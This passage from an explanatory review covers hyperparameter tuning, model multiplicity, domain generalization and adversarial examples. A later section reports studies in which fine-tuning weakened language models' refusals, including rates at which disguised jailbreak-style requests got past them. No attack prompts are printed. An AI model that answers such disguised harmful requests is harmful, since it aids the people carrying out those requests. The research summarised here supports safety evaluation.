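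A standard model of epidemics shows how this can happen even when the model is correct and the data contain no noise. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

r = β − 1/D

Early case counts therefore determine r but not β and D separately. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, all three of these settings fit equally well:

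| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth rate | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% |

D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, and the forecast they got depended on the starting value they gave the fitting program for D. Some forecasts matched the data equally well but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. A separate study of how long patients stay infectious would have narrowed down the forecasts, but more precise counts of early cases would not.

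The usual name for such a group of models is a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into the field in 2001. If L(f) is the loss of model f and L* the lowest loss of any model under consideration, the Rashomon set with tolerance ε is

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

With a tolerance of one percentage point, models A and B belong to the same Rashomon set even at their original scores of 90% and 91%.

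Researchers often restrict the set of similarly accurate models to one type of model trained on one fixed dataset. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) argue for a wider definition that also covers differences in data processing, hyperparameters and selection criteria. That definition fits tuning better, because a search with 500 trials may find dozens of configurations with almost equal scores and return the highest-scoring one, even if its score differs only in the third decimal place.

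### Changing only the random seed

To test whether underspecification occurs in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of the same model with different random seeds. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. Some stress tests used data from a different source, some compared performance across subgroups, and others altered one detail of an input to see whether the prediction changed.

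The study covered image recognition, medical imaging, language and hospital records, with a smaller example from genetics. These are some of the results for images and language:

| Task and model | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
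| Object recognition, BiT | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to, BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender statistics for jobs: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics for jobs: 0.3 to 0.7 |

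BiT is a larger image network with prior training on a much bigger collection, and BERT is a language model from Google. (The BiT copies also differed in how the program drew some of their starting weights.)

The accuracy of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Average accuracy also fell from 75.9% to 19.7%, but that is a separate problem that all 50 copies share. Underspecification accounts for the spread around the average. The random choice of images cannot explain this spread, because with 50,000 images the standard error at 19.7% accuracy is only about 0.2 points.

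In the pronoun test, each sentence mentioned a person by profession and a second person, and its wording made clear which one the pronoun meant. The researchers measured how much a model's answer changed when they switched the pronoun's gender, and correlated this change with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the copies, about as wide a range as the 0.31 to 0.55 found across different types of model in an earlier study. A copy's ordinary accuracy barely predicted its reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

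The medical results are less uniform. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample of those photographs doesn't fully explain the difference. Ten copies of a skin-condition model also seemed to differ in how well they worked for people with different skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four skin types tested.

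A third medical model predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that play no direct part in the diagnosis. Two copies of the model that differed only in their random seed then changed their decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records. A model that relies on the timing of tests could fail at a hospital with a different routine.

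D'Amour and colleagues point out that these experiments probably understate the problem, because they mostly varied only the random seed. A tuner also varies learning rates, batch sizes and architectures, which should produce a larger and more varied set of models with nearly equal accuracy.

Seeds also make small gaps between configurations hard to interpret. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variance between seeds to the usual uncertainty about which of two medical-imaging methods is better:

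variance of the difference = variance from the test set + δ₁² + δ₂²

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the standard deviations of each method's score across seeds. A larger test set shrinks only the first term. If δ₁ and δ₂ are both one percentage point, the seeds alone give the difference a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A method that leads by one point in a single run then has about a 24% chance of being worse on average, however large the test set. Sanchez and colleagues took their δ from studies with fewer than 200 test cases each, and they expect less variation on larger test sets.

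### More models do not have to mean more disagreement

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement between equally good models on individual cases. The number of models in a Rashomon set, the set of these equally good models, doesn't determine how much they disagree, because a large set may contain a hundred near-copies of one model and a small set may contain two models that work very differently. Two models with no mistakes in common disagree whenever either is wrong, whereas 60 models that make exactly the same mistakes never disagree.

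Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in neural-network training: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. For each source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that respect, plus another 100 in which all three varied. They repeated this for three tabular and two image datasets, with four batch sizes.

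Varying the starting weights often produced the smallest Rashomon sets (the networks whose accuracy is within a fixed distance of the best one) but the most disagreement among their members. On a dataset of spoken letters, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points when the starting weights varied, against 0.8 to 1.2 points when data order or dropout varied, so fewer networks qualified. Those that did had started training from different weights and gave more varied predictions. Varying data order or dropout produced larger sets whose members mostly agreed. When all three varied, the results resembled those for starting weights alone.

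The differences between the sources were much smaller on images. Every network in the data-order and dropout groups also started from the same weights, so different starting weights might have led to somewhat different results.

Apicella and colleagues measured disagreement by ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two models in the set give different answers. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but usually stayed below 20% on pictures of clothing. One unusual network among a hundred is enough to make a case count, so the chance that two particular networks disagree is lower.

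### Disagreement in recidivism prediction

Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate how likely a prisoner is to return to prison for a new crime. Judges see assessments based on it when they decide on parole. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled records of about 17,500 releases and built alternative scoring models, which add up whole-number points for each risk factor. They collected 78 models with nearly equal error on the training data and similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups.

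Among 1,881 people released in 2019, two models picked at random from the 78 agreed on 91% of them, on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The points the models assigned to individual risk factors varied considerably, but the models disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Equal accuracy does not guarantee that much agreement. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total is highest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. For a large group of models with an average error of e, the lowest possible average agreement is therefore about

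1 − 2e(1 − e)

If two models each had an error rate of 35%, close to that of the study's basic scoring models on the same people, and their errors were independent, they would agree about 55% of the time. The observed agreement of 91% is much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

Earlier studies of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in the United States, often found substantial disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may explain part of the contrast with their own results. Earlier work limited only the models' error, while Singh and Castillo also required every model to raise the risk score for adverse factors, lower it for progress in rehabilitation, and keep the error gaps between groups small.

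For the remaining disagreements, they propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. Compared with the basic scoring models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as high risk from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders the models missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 71%, partly because most people do not reoffend. The training data also left out recently released people who had not reoffended so far, which would tend to make the models overestimate risk.

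Another way to deal with disagreement is to edit the predictions. The main method in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) repeatedly takes the two models that disagree most, uses validation labels to find which one does worse where they differ, and corrects that model's predictions. This often brought disagreement close to zero with little effect on accuracy. However, models can agree and all be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) note in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. If every photograph in the hospital's validation set follows the same rule about ink, the labels cannot show which of two equally accurate models depends on that rule.

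### What accuracy ignores in the probabilities

Suppose the bank has two loan models, C and D, that make the same prediction for each loan and are right 90% of the time. C gives every prediction a probability of 90% and D gives every prediction 99%, so C is calibrated and D is overconfident.

Log loss separates them. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that actually occurred:

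C: −0.9 · ln 0.90 − 0.1 · ln 0.10 ≈ 0.325

D: −0.9 · ln 0.99 − 0.1 · ln 0.01 ≈ 0.470

D gains a little on the 90% of cases it gets right and loses much more on the 10% it gets wrong. If the same error rate holds among approved applicants, one in ten of them will default, but D predicts only one in a hundred. With an average cost of $6,000 per default, the bank should expect to lose $600 per approved loan. D's probabilities imply a loss of $60, so a bank that used them to set interest rates would charge far too little.

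Calibration is not sufficient either. A model that gives every applicant a 15% risk is perfectly calibrated if 15% of them default, but it does not separate safe applicants from risky ones. Log loss is lower when probabilities are calibrated and when they differ between safe and risky borrowers.

Selecting by accuracy can make calibration worse. Suppose a third configuration is right 90.2% of the time and always states 99% confidence. A search for accuracy would select it over C, although its log loss is about 0.46. How often this happens depends on whether the configurations that gain the last fraction of a point of accuracy also tend to be overconfident. To find out, researchers could select once by accuracy and once by log loss from the same trials, then compare the two winners' calibration on fresh data. Neither D'Amour and colleagues nor the later studies of Rashomon sets described above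 made that comparison. Schneider and colleagues tuned on both measures but compared overtuning rather than calibration. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that selecting by accuracy does not control calibration.

Selecting models by log loss can still leave differences in calibration that become clear only on unfamiliar data. Two of the eye-disease models that D'Amour and colleagues trained differed only in their random seed, and they were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types. On the fifth, unfamiliar type, their calibration clearly differed. A validation score from the first four types, whether accuracy or log loss, would have been little help in predicting this difference.

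### The case for trusting accuracy

Accuracy may well be a better guide than these examples suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data, including photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on shifted data too, and the correlation was strong across architectures, hyperparameters, training-set sizes and lengths of training. If the correlation also holds for the bank's models, a search that raises validation accuracy will normally raise accuracy on next year's applicants.

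The results of D'Amour and colleagues fit this pattern across different networks. BiT beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ordinary images and by 36 points on pixelated ones. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, however, accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on pixelated ones.

Both findings can hold because the range of accuracies differs. Suppose each extra point of ordinary accuracy adds one point on shifted data, and that other influences scatter the shifted scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. Across models whose ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation is

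8 / √(8² + 2²) ≈ 0.97

Among near-equal models with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it is

0.1 / √(0.1² + 2²) ≈ 0.05

A hyperparameter search often makes its largest gains early, and those gains probably carry over to shifted data. Later, the search may be choosing between configurations whose validation scores differ by a tenth of a point, and a difference that small hardly indicates which will do better after a shift.

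The correlation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial image distortions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. D'Amour and colleagues used 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic data. The models did about equally well on British participants, and the rank correlation between their performance there and on non-British participants was only 0.135.

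In other cases, models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which colour served as a shortcut. The researchers gave some training images wrong labels, then tested the models on data where colour was a less reliable clue. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on the shifted data when few labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The correlation stayed positive when training stopped before the model had fitted all the wrong labels. The number of training epochs is a common hyperparameter, so the settings in the search space can affect whether a higher validation score predicts better or worse accuracy on shifted data.

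### Leaving a property to chance or making it worse

A simple formula shows when selecting by accuracy helps another property, leaves it to chance or harms it. Suppose a search compares N independent models, and let ρ be the correlation across them between the validation score and the other property, such as accuracy on pixelated images. If the two are roughly jointly normal, then

expected value for the selected model = average over all models + ρ · m · σ

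where σ is the standard deviation of the property across the models and m is, as before, the expected maximum of N standard normal values. Take σ = 2.4 points, as for the copies of ResNet-50. With 100 models, a correlation of 0.5 gives the winner 3.0 points more than the average model, and a correlation of −0.5 gives it 3.0 points less.

If ρ is zero, selecting by accuracy neither helps nor harms on average. The selected model is effectively a random draw, so it may be several points above or below the average without the user knowing. Most of the seed experiments are close to this case, and a longer search would not change the expected value.

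If the correlation ρ is negative, a longer search increases the expected loss, because m grows with the number of models. At ρ = −0.5, the expected loss is 1.8 points with 10 models, 3.0 with 100 and 3.9 with 1,000. The correlation is negative for the digits with many wrong labels, and also for the ink if models that rely on it more score higher.

The two problems also differ in whether fixing them means accepting lower accuracy. When models are equally accurate, the user can choose between them by a second criterion without giving up accuracy. In a preliminary test, for instance, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time stamps, and it did equally well on ordinary data. The hospital with the ink problem, however, would have to give up one point of validation accuracy to get model A.

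## Does tuning help or harm performance on data unlike the training data?

Suppose the bank wants to lend in a city where it has never had a branch. It has no repayment records from there, so it can't score configurations on that city's borrowers. The search has to use a substitute score calculated from the cities where the bank already lends. Researchers call those cities the source domains and the new city the target domain. Tuning helps in the new city if configurations that do well on the substitute score also tend to do well there.

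### Three selection rules

Suppose the bank has loans from four cities. In pooled validation, it holds out a fifth of the loans from each city and picks the configuration with the best accuracy on the combined held-out loans. This requires one fit per configuration and assumes that applicants in the new city will resemble the current mix of applicants from the four cities.

In leave-one-domain-out validation, the bank trains each configuration four times, each time on three cities, and tests it on the one left out. It picks the configuration with the best average test result and retrains it on all four cities. This rule assumes that the four cities and the new city are all like random draws from the same wider population of cities.

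The two rules can select different configurations. Suppose configuration X lets the trees use the applicant's district and configuration Y does not. X gets 91% on the pooled loans but 78% in left-out cities, because their districts were not in its training data. Y gets 89% and 84%. Pooled validation selects X, while leave-one-domain-out validation selects Y, which is probably the better choice for a new city.

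But leave-one-domain-out has weaknesses. It scores models trained on three cities, while the bank will use a model trained on all four, and the best settings for one may not be the best for the other. Four cities also show very few of the ways cities can differ.

Oracle selection picks the configuration that is most accurate on labelled data from the target. The bank can't do this, but researchers use it to estimate how much a better selection rule could improve accuracy.

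### Why the selection rule belongs with the method

Researchers have proposed many training methods for unfamiliar domains, but for years they tuned them in different ways or did not report how. To compare the methods on equal terms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a test suite called DomainBed, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The suite included nine training methods and seven image datasets, each dataset with several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. For each method and target domain, they ran a random search of 20 trials and applied all three selection rules to the same trials. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

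The table gives the average accuracy on target domains for five of the nine methods.

| Training method | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the source data. IRM searches for features that let one classifier work in every domain. CORAL and MMD make the features of different domains statistically similar, and group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

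If a team tuned IRM with the oracle and compared it with ordinary training tuned by pooled validation, IRM would seem 2.2 points better. When both methods use the same rule, IRM is 0.3 points better with the oracle and about a point worse with either of the other two rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a training method as incomplete until its designers specify how to select its hyperparameters. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three rules.

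Pooled validation also did better than leave-one-domain-out, though most of the gap comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Ordinary training scored 52.0% on this dataset with pooled validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out. Its averages over the other six datasets were 69.5% and 68.7%, respectively.

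DomainBed offers some evidence that ordinary good practice carries over to new domains. With pooled validation, ordinary training beat the best published results on four standard datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that careful tuning contributed, along with a larger network, more varied training images and, on one dataset, more data. They did not measure these contributions separately.

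### A selection rule tested on new datasets

Anyone who designs a selection rule by looking at target results has to test it on other datasets. Zaveri (2026) tests one rule this way in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, a single-author preprint.

The work began with a preliminary study of two datasets. PACS has seven kinds of object in four visual styles, and Multi-Domain Sentiment has reviews of four kinds of product. Zaveri compared pooled validation with a score that rewards configurations for doing well in their weakest source domain:

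score = ½ · (average accuracy over left-out source domains) + ½ · (lowest of those accuracies)

Zaveri used each score to guide two search methods, random search and particle swarm optimisation. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of configurations through the search space, pulling each towards the best settings that it and its neighbours have found. Zaveri ran ten searches for each target domain, and each search tried 100 configurations. The results are in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate.

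| Search method | Selection score | PACS | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | Pooled validation | 73.5% | 83.1% |
| Particle swarm | Average and weakest domain | 73.4% | 82.7% |
| Random search | Pooled validation | 73.0% | 82.9% |
| Random search | Average and weakest domain | 72.5% | 82.5% |

The score that considered domains separately did slightly worse in all four comparisons, although it used three fits per configuration instead of one. With the particle swarm, the difference was −0.34 points on sentiment (95% interval −0.65 to −0.05) and −0.12 on PACS (−1.03 to +0.83), so on PACS the score may have helped or harmed performance. Weak search does not obviously explain the result, because the particle swarm reached higher values of both scores than random search did.

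For the main study, Zaveri fixed a pool of 64 configurations per task, so that every selection rule chose from the same candidates. The configurations varied six hyperparameters of an image network, including two learning-rate settings, the penalty on large weights and dropout. On two datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations and used the results to design a rule with two steps:

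1. Keep the 16 configurations with the best pooled validation scores.
2. Among these, choose the one with the highest average accuracy over left-out source domains minus the standard deviation of those accuracies.

The standard deviation penalises configurations that work well in some domains and badly in others. Without changing the rule, Zaveri then applied it to two datasets not used to design it. TerraIncognita has wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and SVIRO has computer-generated images of the back seats of ten car models. Each location or car model served once as the target, giving 14 target domains. Zaveri trained each selected configuration with five random seeds and averaged the results.

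| Target domain | Pooled validation | Frozen rule | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 100 | 30.8% | 30.1% | −0.66 |
| Location 38 | 20.4% | 23.2% | +2.73 |
| Location 43 | 23.0% | 23.1% | +0.09 |
| Location 46 | 22.0% | 21.6% | −0.38 |
| A-Class | 99.0% | 98.7% | −0.26 |
| Escape | 98.6% | 98.0% | −0.65 |
| Hilux | 96.9% | 97.0% | +0.15 |
| i3 | 85.9% | 85.8% | −0.13 |
| Lexus | 98.2% | 98.1% | −0.07 |
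| Tesla | 97.4% | 96.8% | −0.63 |
| Tiguan | 84.3% | 85.3% | +1.03 |
| Tucson | 95.2% | 97.8% | +2.55 |
| X5 | 93.7% | 89.4% | −4.27 |
| Zoe | 95.5% | 95.3% | −0.23 |

The frozen rule won on five targets and lost on nine. When the two datasets are weighted equally, its average advantage is 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. Weighting the 14 targets equally instead makes the average negative, at −0.05 points, because SVIRO has more targets and the rule did worse there.

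The interval runs from a loss of two thirds of a point to a gain of almost one point, so this result doesn't show that the two rules are equally good. To show that, Zaveri would have had to name a difference too small to matter, say half a point, and find an interval wholly within half a point of zero.

It also does not show that scores based on left-out domains fail in general. Zaveri confirmed one rule on two datasets with one network, trained for only 200 steps per fit. Five wins against nine losses is also weak evidence of harm, since 14 tosses of a fair coin give five heads or fewer about 21% of the time.

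The study shows that a better score on the source domains does not always mean a better model on the target. In all 14 cases, the frozen rule found a configuration with a higher second-step score than the pooled winner, but only five of these configurations did better on the target. Zaveri suggests several possible reasons: the differences between source domains may not be the ones that matter for the target, models trained on one fewer domain may need other settings, and a penalty on variation can respond to noise. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

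Zaveri later compared nine alternatives to pooled validation on all four datasets, and none met the criteria for further testing. On the two confirmation datasets, whether the two-step rule beat pooled validation depended on the training seed for 11 of 14 targets.

Plain pooled validation worked fairly well. On the eight targets of VLCS and Office-Home, the configuration it chose was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64, while the median configuration was 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best, depending on the target. Tuning on familiar domains gained at least 1.8 points on average over the median configuration. The rank correlation between pooled score and target accuracy was 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on Office-Home. But as with the image networks in the previous section, a strong correlation over a wide range of accuracies does little to predict the order of the best few configurations.

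### Tuning for the worst-served group

Even when the bank knows all the groups it will serve, an average can hide one for which the model works badly. Suppose 10% of applicants are self-employed, and the search has found two configurations:

| Configuration | Employees | Self-employed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 70% | 89.8% |
| Second | 90% | 82% | 89.2% |

Tuning for average accuracy selects the first, while tuning for accuracy in the worst-served group selects the second, which is 0.6 points less accurate overall but 12 points more accurate for the self-employed.

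To do this, the bank needs to know which group each validation loan belongs to. It needs the same information for the training loans only if the training method uses it, as group DRO does. It also needs enough validation loans from every group. Only about 200 of the 2,000 validation loans come from self-employed applicants, so the standard error of the second configuration's 82% accuracy on this group is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the overall accuracy.

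The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to understate true performance. If ten groups of 200 loans each have a true accuracy of 85%, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 81% on average. A search that maximizes the lowest score therefore partly selects configurations for which no group scored low by chance. This makes overtuning more likely, so small groups need more validation data or repeated cross-validation.

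The DomainBed results do not settle whether group DRO improves accuracy on the worst domain. With pooled validation, its average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than ordinary training's, but group DRO aims to improve the worst domain, possibly at the expense of the average. All three selection rules also chose its hyperparameters by average accuracy, which works against that aim.

Zaveri's preliminary study is a more direct test for new domains, because half of its selection score was accuracy in the weakest source domain. Improving the weakest source domain did not noticeably improve the weakest target. On PACS, accuracy on sketches, the weakest target, was 53.0% with this selection score and 52.9% with pooled validation. On sentiment, accuracy on the weakest target averaged 79.85% with both.

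Self-employed applicants appear both in the validation data and among future applicants, so validation accuracy for this group estimates what the bank wants to improve, which is accuracy on future self-employed applicants. Accuracy in the weakest of four known cities is much weaker evidence about accuracy in a fifth.

### Using target data without labels

The bank may receive applications from the new city long before it knows who repays. If it also knew each applicant's probability of default, it could calculate the expected loss of any model f there:

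expected loss = average over new applicants x of [ Σ p(y | x) · L(y, f(x)) ]

Here p(y | x) is the probability of outcome y for an applicant with details x, and the sum runs over the two outcomes.

Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, use an expected loss of this kind to decide which examples to label. Their method estimates how much adding each candidate to the training data would reduce the loss on an unlabelled target set, then selects the most useful one for labelling. It avoids retraining the model for every candidate by calculating how a small increase in that candidate's weight would change the fitted model.

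Yao and colleagues also apply their method to hyperparameter tuning, but their goal is the expected score of the configuration that the surrogate model recommends. Ranking the bank's configurations by their estimated loss in the new city would apply the same idea differently and would depend on two assumptions.

The main assumption is that p(y | x) is the same in the target as in the source data. The new city may have more young or more indebted applicants, but applicants with the same details must be equally likely to default in both places. If a factory closure has made everyone in the new city twice as likely to default, that change can't be detected from the applications alone.

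The other assumption is that the bank can estimate p(y | x) well. To estimate it, Yao and colleagues average the predictions of several models trained on resampled data. Using each model's own probabilities instead would be a mistake. For example, the equally accurate models C and D predict with 90% and 99% confidence. Judged by their own probabilities, C has an expected log loss of 0.325 and D only 0.056, so a search would select the overconfident D, although its actual log loss is higher.

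### Keeping what a pretrained model could already do

Many developers take a model that someone else has trained on a large and varied dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. The original model may handle many inputs that the smaller dataset does not contain, and fine-tuning can preserve or destroy that ability.

Suppose the bank fine-tunes a language model to answer customers' questions about loans. The original model refuses to help forge a payslip. The bank's training and validation data contain only ordinary questions, so weakening this refusal does not lower a configuration's score in the search. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make language models more willing to answer harmful requests.

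Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poorly chosen settings cause much of the safety loss after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a dataset of about 14,400 harmless instructions and answers. With standard settings, the model gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of a set of harmful requests. Better settings reduced this to 4.6% and raised a general usefulness score from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10. On Alpaca, another harmless dataset, unsafe answers fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but usefulness also fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7.

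The safer settings had lower learning rates, larger batches, or more gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before changing the weights. All three tend to make training steadier. Kim and colleagues trained the slower configurations for more epochs to check that they were not safer merely because they had learned less. In one comparison at a reduced learning rate, longer training lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 15.6% to 8.6%, with similar or better usefulness.

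They attribute this to how far the weights move. When they added random noise to the original weights, the model stopped refusing at a noise level where its usefulness had only begun to decline. Fine-tuned models whose weights had moved farther from the original also tended to give more unsafe answers.

Their other remedy is weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. They tested both remedies on two more models, again with Dolly. In the table, disguised requests are harmful requests written to get past a refusal.

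| Model | Test | Standard settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unsafe answers, direct requests | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| | Unsafe answers, disguised requests | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| | Score on harmless prompts | 80.5% | 74.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Unsafe answers, direct requests | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| | Unsafe answers, disguised requests | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
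| | Score on harmless prompts | 88.6% | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| Phi-3 3B | Unsafe answers, direct requests | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| | Unsafe answers, disguised requests | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |
| | Score on harmless prompts | 82.9% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

Tuning clearly reduced unsafe answers to direct requests, but scores on harmless prompts fell by 5 to 9 points, and the tuned models still gave unsafe answers to about half or more of the disguised requests. The experiment shows only that safer settings exist, and a search that optimizes only task performance might not choose them.

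It is less clear why weight averaging works. Kim and colleagues give the update as

average(t) = η · average(t − 1) + (1 − η) · weights(t)

and say that the average keeps information from the original model. But with η = 0.25, which gave the best trade-off in their tests, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. If the formula matches the program they ran, the average is always close to the latest weights, and the benefit must have another source. A simpler experiment supports their general idea better. Mixing a share of the original weights back into the fine-tuned model reduced unsafe answers while usefulness stayed fairly steady.

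The training data also matter. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ORCA, a third harmless dataset, the share of unsafe answers stayed at or below 0.2%.

### When accuracy selects the checkpoint

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, examined the case closer to ordinary tuning, in which models are selected for their accuracy on the task. They fine-tuned four models on four tasks with checkable answers, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. For each model and task, they tried four LoRA configurations, saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, and kept the most accurate of the 20 checkpoints. They then posed 1,840 unsafe requests to the models and judged the answers with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta.

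| Model | Before fine-tuning | Maths problems | Science questions with reasoning | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The share of answers judged harmful rose in 11 of the 16 cases, but in 10 of the 16 it changed by less than three points. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two epochs and then declined, while accuracy kept rising. Selecting checkpoints by accuracy therefore tended to favour later ones, which were also safer.

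The two largest increases are probably measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models lost the ability to hold a conversation and often replied to unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as harmful, although a single letter doesn't help anyone carry out an unsafe request.

Other conclusions also depended on the test used. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one collection of unsafe requests and less safe on another. As the smallest model trained on Alpaca, its share of harmful answers often fell while the share of requests it complied with rose. A search could select a different model depending on which of these measures it used as its safety score.

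The four configurations in these experiments differed in the size and placement of the LoRA matrices but not in learning rate or batch size, so the experiments do not test Kim and colleagues' explanation. LoRA itself may account for some of the small changes. Kim and colleagues found that using LoRA instead of training all the weights reduced unsafe answers from 16.0% to 3.7%.

Researchers still disagree about whether some loss of safety is unavoidable in fine-tuning. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how well a model can keep its safety while gaining a new skill. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the weight changes that improve task performance conflict with those that preserve safety. By contrast, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning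 to Stay Safe*, attribute the loss to training objectives that do not adapt to risk. Their method estimates risk during training and restricts weight changes accordingly. They report that models of 3 to 8 billion parameters stayed safe and performed competitively on their tasks. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trace more of the damage to training examples with large gradients, and reduce it by leaving those examples out.

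These findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. If improving performance on the task pushes the weights in a direction that weakens refusals, the learning rate, batch size and choice of examples still determine how far the weights move. Good settings can then keep the weakening small without eliminating it.

The rule for choosing among trials also affects how much safety a tuned model keeps. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA that removes weight changes likely to harm safety, on Llama 3.1 8B and the maths problems. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint solved 67.8% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 3.2% of the unsafe requests. The safest checkpoint reduced harmful answers only slightly, to 2.5%, and solved just 49.7% of the problems.

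## How does tuning affect resistance to adversarial attacks?

Fine-tuned language models that refused a direct harmful request often answered a disguised one. Classifiers have a similar weakness, because someone can alter an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Such an input is an adversarial example. For an image x with true label y, it is a changed image x + δ for which

prediction(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

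A common limit on attacks is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. People can hardly see a change this small.

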